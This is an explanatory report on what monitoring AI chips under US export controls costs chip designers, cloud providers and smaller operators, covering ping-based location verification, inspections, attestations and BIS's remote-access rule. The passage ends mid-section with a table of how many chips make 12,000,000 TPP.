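# What monitoring AI chips costs chip makers, cloud providers and smaller operators, and who bears it

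## What is compute monitoring, and which costs count?

Compute monitoring is any arrangement by which a government or supplier learns where AI chips are, who uses them or what they are used for. AI chips are the processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies install by the thousand in data centers to train and run AI models. US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, so the rules that matter most are US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

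The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. At first a company mainly had to work out whether a shipment needed a license. Smuggling has since made that check look inadequate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A company in a restricted country can also rent chips over the internet without importing any. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on such remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how much computing power a buyer accumulates and uses over time, which makes the controls more "operational and compliance driven". Companies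 have to do that compliance work, and even those that sell nothing to China must now show that they don't.

### One chip's path

The path starts with a designer such as Nvidia or AMD, which also writes the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A government can require the designer to prove what the chip can do. US rules measure this as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The designer may also have to show where it is headquartered and who owns it.

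The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. A foundry knows who its customer is and which process node (generation of manufacturing technology) it is using, but it knows much less about what the finished chip will do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may bar the foundry from analyzing the design file, that the chip's performance is hard to judge from the file anyway, and that a dishonest customer can misstate it. BIS therefore prefers facts a foundry can check, such as the node and the number of transistors.

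A foundry may not even know how many transistors the final product has, because a packaging and test company (an "OSAT" in US rules) assembles the finished silicon into packages and tests them. BIS describes a customer who orders silicon with slightly fewer than the 50 billion transistors that served as a warning sign for foundries, then hires a packaging company to build it into a product above the export threshold. The foundry then has to ask what the final product contains, which the packaging company can prove.

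A server maker puts the packaged chips into computers, which a distributor and perhaps a reseller then sell on. Tavenner notes that each of these sales is an opportunity for smuggling. The sellers have serial numbers, delivery addresses and the name of the next buyer. They could have to prove that the buyer exists and is the real user, not a front, and that the servers arrived. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a version of the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported chips, that would cover all of these sellers. It would let the Commerce Department demand records from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting a covered chip, and keep a list of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

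Many chips end up with a cloud provider, which may be a hyperscaler (one of the few very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google) or a neocloud (a newer and usually smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips). The provider runs the building, so it can show where the chips are. It also has the contracts with the end users, so it is the first firm on the chips' path that can say who the end users are, who owns them and how much computing they use. The purpose of the work is harder to establish from outside, and the end user may be the only one able to prove it.

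Different companies hold the information that monitoring requires. The designer and the packaging company can establish a chip's capability long before anyone knows who will use it, while the cloud provider knows the user but largely takes the chip's history on trust. A good part of the cost of monitoring comes from sharing information that firms would otherwise keep private, sometimes for sound commercial reasons.

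### Attestations, notices and audits

A chip attestation is a cryptographically signed message from a chip that proves its identity and reports its state. The chip signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from that chip. Ping-based location verification depends on such a message to identify the chip while it exchanges timed signals with servers at known locations. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a server sends a signal, the chip replies with its authenticated identity, and the delay sets a maximum distance between them.

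A legal attestation is a firm's signed statement that it meets a rule, with penalties if the statement is false. It involves no cryptography, and its value depends on whether the signer knows the facts and has something to lose. That probably explains the conditions in the Huizenga text. US-headquartered firms, their subsidiaries and others that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable could periodically state that all chips are accounted for, provided they keep continuous, secure control of the chips through operation, repair and disposal. A chip attestation requires spending on engineers and servers, while a legal attestation requires spending on staff to count the chips and a lawyer to approve the statement before an executive signs it.

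Notices are the reports, license applications and customer records that a firm hands over or keeps ready. Their contents often come from a know-your-customer check, in which the firm verifies who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product or service. When a foundry reports on certain designers, for instance, it must give the Bureau of Industry and Security the designer's name, address and contact person, a completed vetting form, and a description of each category of controlled chip sold. Notice requirements can extend far along the supply chain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) says the bill would require even firms that need no export license to supply information on request. A firm can usually file a report after the goods have left, but a license application delays the sale until the agency replies.

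In an audit, someone outside the firm checks the facts. Officials or contractors may visit a data center and count the chips, or a laboratory may measure the chips' performance.

A single rule can combine all of these. Since January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has reviewed applications to export chips of roughly the class of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets the conditions. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from US customers and that the Chinese buyer will screen its own remote users. The exporter must also list any remote users based in, or with a parent company in, China or any of seven other places, such as Russia and Iran. Before the chips are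 exported, an independent laboratory headquartered in the US must test them in the US. The laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip, so the cost of testing depends more on the number of batches than on the number of chips.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the duties now in force are less than two years old. The foundry due diligence rule dates from January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approved status under it. The remote-access rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), followed in November 2026. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

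Congress may add more requirements. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which the House had not yet voted on. The bill would require businesses to track their chips and the Commerce Department to license remote access, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). In the table, "supplier-imposed" marks a duty that a firm has because its supplier needs the result to comply with a rule.

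| Duty | Who owes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vet chip designers and report on those not yet approved | Foundries | In force |
| Apply to BIS for approved status | Chip designers | In force |
| Rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is export-controlled | Foundries, packaging and test companies | In force |
| Certify sales, list remote users and arrange lab tests for H200-class chips going to China | Exporters | In force |
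| Screen the remote users of those chips | Chinese buyers | Supplier-imposed |
| Check customers for owners in China and other arms-embargoed countries | Data centers, foreign foundries, chip exporters | In force |
| Get a license to supply data centers that rent large amounts of computing to companies from those countries | Exporters and later sellers | In force |
| Get a license, or report the sale if the buyer is a US company, for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Exporters | In force |
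| Make the location of exported chips verifiable | Designers and exporters | Proposed |
| Get a license for remote access under a statute | Firms offering remote access | Proposed |
| Get licenses worldwide under the AI Diffusion Rule | Exporters | Withdrawn |

### What a firm spends

Some of the costs are one-time setup costs. A designer that wants its chips to respond to pings has to write, test and distribute the firmware. Transformer reports research estimating that rolling out such an update might cost less than a million dollars. A cloud provider may have to rebuild its sign-up process to record who owns each customer.

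Firms also pay every year for a compliance officer, a subscription to a database of sanctioned companies, and outside lawyers on call. These costs are fixed, meaning they hardly depend on how many chips or customers a firm has. The one-off engineering is fixed in this sense too. The paperwork for approved status is a small example of a fixed cost. BIS expected its deadline extension to add 20 approved designers and 385 hours of work, or about 19 hours per designer, and that estimate doesn't depend on how many chips a designer sells.

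Variable costs grow with the business. Someone has to inspect each additional rack of servers and check each new customer. Inspection costs and customer-check costs need not rise together, since a provider can rent 10,000 chips to one customer or to a thousand.

Delay is easy to overlook because nobody is billed for it, so the hours spent filling in a form can be a poor measure of what a license requirement costs. Suppose, for illustration, that a buyer has financed $10 million of servers at 10 percent a year and waits 90 days for a license. The interest over that period is about $250,000, and the customer who was going to rent the servers may have signed with somebody else by then.

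Legal risk is also a cost. It includes the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, plus whatever a firm spends or gives up to reduce that chance. Unclear rules raise this cost. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments "contestable", so operators may have to pay for legal advice about arrangements they made before the rule existed.

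### Monitoring costs and lost sales

Sales lost to export controls should be counted separately from the cost of monitoring, though people often add the two together. For example, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Any revenue Nvidia lost as a result would be a cost of the ban, because the loss would be just as large if tracking chips cost nothing.

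The H200 rule similarly requires an exporter to certify that its shipments of a product to China and Macau will total no more than half of its shipments to US customers. A designer that sells 400,000 units in the United States and has Chinese orders for 300,000 would have to turn away 100,000 of them, regardless of how long certification takes its staff or what the laboratory charges.

A workable test is to imagine the same prohibitions without monitoring and count only the costs that monitoring adds. If a lawful buyer switches to a foreign supplier because it dislikes having its chips tracked, the lost profit counts. So does the profit lost when a nervous cloud provider stops serving an entire country where most customers are legitimate. But if a location check exposes a front company, the lost sales are a cost of the prohibition, because the seller was never allowed to supply that customer.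 The seller may lose nothing while chips are scarce, since another buyer will take them. The fees and waiting involved in a license application are monitoring costs, but the revenue lost if the license is refused is not.

The test is hard to apply. A company can count the orders it turned away, but it will seldom know whether a customer who stopped responding objected to the tracking, the delay or the price.

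### Cost per chip

For comparing firms of different sizes, the useful quantity is the average cost per chip:

average cost per chip = F/n + v

The average cost per chip is F/n + v, where F is the fixed cost over some period, n is the number of chips that share it, and v is the cost each chip adds. As n grows, F/n approaches zero and the average approaches v.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only location system would probably cost under $1 million, including several years of upkeep. If the fixed cost F is the full $1 million and the cost per chip v is $2, a number chosen only for illustration, the average cost across a million chips is $3 per chip. An operator that had to build the same system for its own 10,000 chips would pay $102 per chip, and one with 1,000 chips would pay $1,002.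 Halving v would lower the average from $3 to $2 across a million chips, but only from $1,002 to $1,001 for the operator with 1,000.

The result depends heavily on whose chips n counts, which depends on who is required to do the monitoring. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) names BIS, the chip designers and trusted third parties as candidates for keeping track of where each chip should be. If a designer does this for every chip it sells, the fixed cost is spread across all of them and an operator with 1,000 chips bears a dollar per chip, whereas if every operator must do it alone, each one pays the full F.

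Customer checks add cm/n to the cost per chip, where m is the number of customers, c is the cost of each check and n is the number of chips. At an illustrative $1,000 a check, a neocloud that rents 10,000 chips to five customers pays an extra 50 cents per chip, and one that rents the same number to 500 customers pays an extra $50. The fixed cost F also tends to jump when a firm enters a new country and has to hire lawyers there, which the formula leaves out.

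The formula gives the cost to the firm that does the work, which may not be the firm that pays. Pass-through is the share of a cost increase that a seller recovers through higher prices. If a server maker spends $100 per chip on compliance and raises its price by $60, its pass-through is 60 percent. Its customers pay $60 and its owners pay $40. Firms can also pass on the work itself, as an H200 exporter does when it relies on the Chinese buyer's staff to screen remote users. A neocloud with a few thousand chips might owe BIS nothing on a particular purchase and still bear monitoring costs, through higher server prices and the days its employees spend answering the seller's questions about its customers.

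## What does it cost to show where a chip is?

Congress has come closer to requiring location verification than any other part of compute monitoring. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and four House members introduced a companion bill six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Cotton's bill would have required a location verification mechanism on export-controlled chips. Later versions accept several methods of showing that a chip is where it should be, and these methods differ greatly in cost.

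### What the Chip Security Act would require

The amendment that Huizenga offered to the annual defense bill in June 2026 sets out the requirement in detail, though negotiators may have changed some of it since. Every covered chip that a firm exports, or later resells or moves abroad, would need a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to check that nobody has diverted it to a country under a US arms embargo. The mechanism need not be a device. The text accepts four kinds:

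| Mechanism | What happens | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit or inventory | Someone periodically visits the approved site and checks the chips | Travel and labor |
| Legal attestation | A US-based or otherwise trusted firm periodically states that it can account for every chip | Record-keeping and legal risk |
| Ping-based location verification | The chip answers timed signals from a trusted server | Software, servers and follow-up |
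| Anything else the Commerce Secretary accepts | The method shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip | Depends on the method |

The Commerce Secretary would decide which of these a firm may use, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies based on the risk of diversion. An American hyperscaler might therefore sign a statement about its data center in Malaysia, while a local neocloud has to answer pings.

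The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on the methods it plans to propose, 270 days to publish proposed regulations, and one year to issue the final rule. If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027 and the proposed rule in late September. A firm that waited for the proposal before spending anything would have about three months to get ready. Commerce would review the mechanisms two years after enactment and annually for the next three years, and could require stronger ones.

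The amendment also calls for Commerce to analyze costs in the assessment behind its 210-day report. Commerce would have to recommend mechanisms that are technically feasible and cost-effective, and would impose the requirement only "to the extent consistent with" those recommendations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), had "to the maximum extent practicable" instead. Under the June wording, a finding that some method costs too much could narrow what firms have to do. The later reviews would have to cover how any stronger mechanism would affect chip performance and what it would cost a smuggler to get around it.

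The final rule could also require firms to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still outside the embargoed countries, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This could be one of the more expensive parts of the law, because a check can fail for many reasons unrelated to smuggling.

Other provisions hold costs down. The requirement would cover only chips for data centers, and only those outside the United States. Foundries would have no obligations unless they also design the chips. The text does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware, which would have meant redesigning products and would not have helped with chips already sold. Commerce could also waive requirements that put an undue burden on US competitiveness, if it meets some further conditions and sends Congress a quantitative justification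 30 days beforehand. Exporters may also benefit, since the 210-day report must include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips that carry a mechanism.

The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the chip measures to the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The negotiated text of December 8 contains the Chip Security Act. The bill was before the House Rules Committee on December 9, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to a Swedish news report (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

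### How a ping limits where a chip can be

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than a known speed, so a chip that answers quickly must be nearby. A check goes roughly like this:

1. A landmark server, which is an ordinary server at a known and trusted location, sends the chip a fresh challenge and notes the time.
2. The chip answers with a chip attestation that includes the challenge.
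3. The server notes when the answer arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance and compares the result with a map.

The conversion in the last step is simple:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers from the server. We divide by two because the signal travels to the chip and back.

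IAPS worked through two cases with real network measurements. In the first, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The signal's round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds, which means the chip is within 933 kilometers of Osaka. The cities are only about 400 kilometers apart, but the bound is larger because cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay. It is still tight enough to make China implausible. In the second case, the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai. The round trip to Osaka takes 48.48 milliseconds, so the chip could be anywhere within 4,848 kilometers, an area that includes Japan and much of China. This result can't show whether the chip is in China, so somebody has to investigate further.

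A fast answer can therefore clear a chip, but a slow one reveals little about where the chip is. Some answers will be very slow even when no one has tampered with the chip. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. The formula converts 356 milliseconds to a maximum distance of 35,600 kilometers. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement doesn't rule out any location.

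The cost of coverage depends on geography, because a landmark can clear a chip only when the measured distance between them is shorter than the distance from the landmark to the nearest restricted territory. Singapore is roughly 2,000 kilometers from Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, so a landmark there could confirm that any chip answering within 20 milliseconds is outside China. A landmark 100 kilometers from the Chinese border would need an answer within one millisecond, and in practice only chips in the same city are likely to respond that fast. IAPS suggests that a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, but that a single landmark might cover just one metropolitan area in East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. The regions that need the most landmarks are largely the ones where regulators worry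 most about smuggling.

### What a ping leaves unanswered

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. By the formula, 20 miles is a round trip of a third of a millisecond. That is enough to tell Japan from China but not one data center from another across town. Greater precision costs more, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes more generally that the right method depends on how precise a location a firm needs and what it will accept in power, performance and cost. Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few meters, but the signals may not reach equipment inside a data center and are easy to falsify.

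Pings also work only when a chip is switched on and connected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when they change hands. Some data centers stay off the internet permanently for security reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, presents on-site audits as the option for these data centers, so their operators would pay for visits instead of software.

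A determined, well-funded adversary may sometimes be able to mislead the system. IAPS compares it to an email spam filter, which people find useful even though it misses some spam. CSET supports location verification on balance but thinks its shortcomings have received too little attention. It values verification mainly for producing leads and raising smugglers' costs.

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or for what. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, a Tech Policy Press article critical of the bill, gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be running regional services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would return the same location in both cases. The article also argues that tracking at scale would need vast infrastructure. This seems right for drawing intelligence from the movements of every chip,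 but much less so for checking whether a chip is outside China. To learn who uses a chip, a firm still has to pay separately for customer checks.

### Pricing a ping system

The 2024 IAPS estimate of under $1 million for several years is the most specific public figure, and its inputs are worth a look. IAPS thought that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year each to house and maintain. It called these figures "extremely tentative". Multiplying them out gives the following totals for the servers alone:

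| Landmarks | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | $180,000 to $540,000 | $276,000 to $852,000 |
| 36 | $270,000 to $810,000 | $414,000 to $1,278,000 |
| 48 | $360,000 to $1,080,000 | $552,000 to $1,704,000 |

The estimate holds easily if server costs are at the low end, but at the high end the servers alone use up the whole million, leaving nothing for the rest of a working system.

The first of those other needs is firmware. Each chip needs a secret key, secure storage for it, and a program that answers the landmarks. IAPS judged that recent Nvidia and AMD chips already contain security modules that could probably do this after a firmware update. The chip doesn't have to keep accurate time, which would be harder, because the landmark can do all the timing. As an illustration with assumed figures, three engineers spending a year writing, testing and distributing the update, at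 $300,000 each including overheads, would add $900,000. The designer would have to repeat part of the work for each new generation of chips.

Someone also has to keep a registry. A ping shows roughly where a chip is, but a regulator needs to know where the chip should be to judge whether that location is suspicious. IAPS describes a registry holding each chip's identifier, the company that bought it and the place where it runs. The database is cheap to set up but harder to keep correct, because every resale, repair, relocation and disposal creates a new entry, and the firm that knows about the change may be a small reseller with no dealings with the chip's designer. If Commerce kept the registry, as the June amendment would allow, the government would pay for the database and firms would bear the cost of entering the data.

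The last item, following up alarms, could easily be the largest. Counting alarms by site makes sense because the chips in one building share a network connection and tend to fail a check together. As an illustration, if 1,000 sites each produced an inconclusive result twice a year, and an employee spent two hours at $100 an hour looking for a cause, such as a rerouted cable or a changed firewall setting, that work would cost $400,000 a year. If one alarm in 20 remained unexplained and led to a $12,000 visit, the 100 visits would cost another $1.2 million. Follow-up would then cost $1.6 million a year, more than IAPS expected the whole scheme to cost over several years.

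Pings would still be cheap for an industry whose products sell for tens of thousands of dollars each. If the true cost were $10 million, ten times the IAPS ceiling, a designer that spread it over a million chips would pay $10 per chip. But while the designer pays for firmware only once and everyone shares the landmarks, whoever runs the data center has to deal with most of the alarms. An operator with a single site and an unreliable connection could spend more per chip on explaining alarms than the designer spends per chip on the entire system.

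### Pings against inspections

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) concluded that location verification was possible for a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The study favored a larger undertaking than the software IAPS priced. It proposed a centralized ping system in which one body knows the intended location of every chip, with physical inspections to investigate leads.

Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner that the team had compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. The others all failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

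The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling the cost of pings and physical inspections and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This result is strong for a model because the ranking doesn't depend on one particular combination of assumptions. However, the simulations can't show that the researchers chose the right range of inputs, and nobody has yet tested a mandatory ping system against real smugglers.

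Detections per dollar ranks the methods but doesn't give any firm a figure to budget. It counts every dollar regardless of who spends it, so the method that is cheaper overall could still cost a particular operator more.

### What one inspection costs

The reason inspections do badly is easier to see by building up the cost of a visit. The figures here are illustrative, for two inspectors who fly to a data center abroad:

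| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| *For each visit* | |
| Two return flights | $3,000 |
| Hotels and local transport | $1,000 |
| Four days each for preparation, travel and the report, at $750 a day | $6,000 |
| *For each day of counting* | |
| Two inspectors at $750 | $1,500 |
| A data center technician to escort them and open racks | $500 |

Each visit thus has a fixed cost of $10,000. If inspectors can check 1,000 chips a day, or 125 servers with eight chips each, checking adds $2 per chip. For S sites and N chips, one round of inspections costs $10,000 × S + $2 × N.

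| Operator | Visits | Counting | Total | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site, 500 chips | $10,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 | $22 |
| 1 site, 10,000 chips | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $3 |
| 10 sites, 100,000 chips | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $3 |
| 200 sites, 100,000 chips | $2,000,000 | $200,000 | $2,200,000 | $22 |

The number of chips per site determines the cost per chip. Company size matters only to the extent that larger companies have larger sites. A large telecom firm with its chips spread across 200 small facilities pays as much per chip as a startup with one room.

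Inspectors can save time by checking a sample of the chips, but this mostly helps operators of big sites. Checking a tenth of the chips cuts the cost at the 10,000-chip site from $30,000 to $12,000. At the 500-chip site it saves only $900 of the $11,000 cost, because the inspectors still have to travel there.

The cost gap between inspections and pings grows when the checks are repeated. Four rounds of inspections a year would cost the small site $88 per chip, while a server can ping the same chips every day for almost nothing. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that the Chip Security Act requires only "periodic" audits and argues that they should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Unannounced inspections would cost even more, because an agency can't combine ten data centers into one cheap trip with flights booked months ahead.

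Video inspections avoid the travel. In *Near-Term Verification Methods*, IAPS says they take fewer resources than visits but are easier to fake, and CSET's team rejected them for security reasons. IAPS suggests using pings as the first check and a video call or visit only when something looks wrong. An operator would then pay for an inspection only after an anomaly, which is fairer to small sites than a fixed schedule, provided that they don't produce more anomalies than large ones.

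Who pays for an inspection depends on who carries it out. When BIS sends its own officers, taxpayers cover most of the cost and the operator gives up a day of a technician's time. An operator that has to hire an auditor pays the full cost. Chip designers also pay for some visits, as Nvidia does when it checks customers' sites after shipment.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On November 30, 2026, while Congress was negotiating, Nvidia, the largest supplier, announced on its own that it would require neoclouds, a type of cloud company, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence if they are based outside the United States. Nvidia says that customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, and that it already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is a large deployment, but the estimated number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025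 is more than four times as large.

Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, initially as a way for customers to monitor how their chips perform across data centers. It assesses location from server telemetry (status data machines report about themselves) and from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Using delays to assess location relies on the same principle as the ping. Nvidia's announcement did not list which chip generations the tool supports, which matters to any neocloud with older hardware. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia also did not give a start date.

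Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free. A neocloud still has to install it, let it send data out of the building, have its security staff review it, and perhaps explain it to customers who rent whole servers and expect privacy. If that takes 100 hours at $100 an hour, again an illustrative figure, the cost is 50 cents per chip for a provider with 20,000 GPUs and $10 per chip for one with 1,000. Both are small next to the price of a GPU. But a provider may lose customers who insist on a closed network.

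Nvidia imposes the requirement, not a regulator, so a provider that finds it burdensome can't comment on a proposed rule or ask for a waiver under the statute. It can negotiate with Nvidia if it buys enough chips for Nvidia to consider its objections. The requirement doesn't apply to hyperscalers or American neoclouds, and this may affect competition.

Nvidia has also taken on costs. It will keep checking sites after shipment, and in the same announcement it created a chief compliance officer post and a national security team under a new vice president. Only part of this expense is for location verification, because the new staff will also handle remote access and other export rules.

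### "Potentially infeasible"

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Transformer reported that, in a separate letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the association and other industry bodies called the requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. The assessment in the June amendment would meet part of that request, but Commerce would carry it out after the law had passed.

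Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm the account.

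Foster wants the bill to pass, and a remembered remark from a meeting is weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later is better evidence, because a company probably wouldn't make a tool compulsory for customers worldwide if it doubted that the tool could run in their data centers. The announcement makes it hard to argue that location checks are technically infeasible on current Nvidia hardware.

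The evidence better supports the association's other two adjectives. Fleet Intelligence has so far run mostly for customers who chose to install it, and it may perform differently among people with something to hide. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. The association also represents companies with far fewer engineers than Nvidia, and a firmware project that Nvidia can easily absorb might delay a small designer's next product.

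## What does it cost a cloud provider to check and report its customers?

Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is renting a chip, and until November 2026 US export rules seldom required anyone to find out. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a January 2009 advisory opinion by BIS that its rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. BIS confirmed that view in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in Japan or Malaysia.

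According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 to rent 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years. A provider that signed such a contract in 2025 couldn't have included the cost of a 2026 rule in its price.

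BIS's remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. It is an interim final rule, which binds firms while BIS collects comments, here until January 19, 2027, so firms are now paying to comply with terms that may still change.

### Two license requirements

One license requirement depends on who will use the computing power. An exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places, such as a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary. BIS decides applications case by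 case.

US export rules define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer knowledge from a firm's deliberate failure to look. A seller therefore can't escape the requirement by not asking who its customers are. The customer checks BIS requires must also cover any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places, not only the location of the ultimate parent's headquarters. A French startup with a minority investor in Shanghai may need no license, but its cloud provider has to find the investor to know that.

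The requirement still applies after the chips arrive. If a data center opens with European customers and later gives a Chinese company more than the threshold, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change needs a license. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a firm that had no part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content doesn't apply.

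*No Red Flags*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips in those data centers never leave the country, so the cost of these checks falls mainly on data centers overseas.

The other license requirement depends on where the chips are going. Sellers need a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which BIS considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, whether or not anyone Chinese will use them. Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the transaction. This exemption gives them an advantage over local rivals. But an American cloud company that rents more than the threshold to a Chinese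 company from a data center in Malaysia still needs a license for its chips.

| Buyer's headquarters | Data center | Up to 12,000,000 TPP for companies from listed places | More than 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Malaysia | Report | License |
| Malaysia | Malaysia | License | License |
| Japan | Malaysia | License | License |
| Japan | Japan | No license | License |

Another exception covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. A Chinese retailer could rent thousands of chips for this without triggering the data center requirement. But to rely on the exception, a provider needs some evidence of what the customer is running, and it may never have collected that evidence.

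Data centers that were already serving companies from the listed places above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying by that date is not enough. If an operator spends 40 days working out who owns its customers and another 20 preparing the application, BIS has 30 days left to decide. The rule also allows some shipments that were already on their way on November 19 to arrive within about a month.

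### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

An H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. For the newer B200 the calculation is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which depend on skipping some of the zeros in the data, but US rules use the lower figures. Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips a data center can provide:

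| Chip | TPP | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Most chips without a license | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 757 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333.33 | 333 | 41 |

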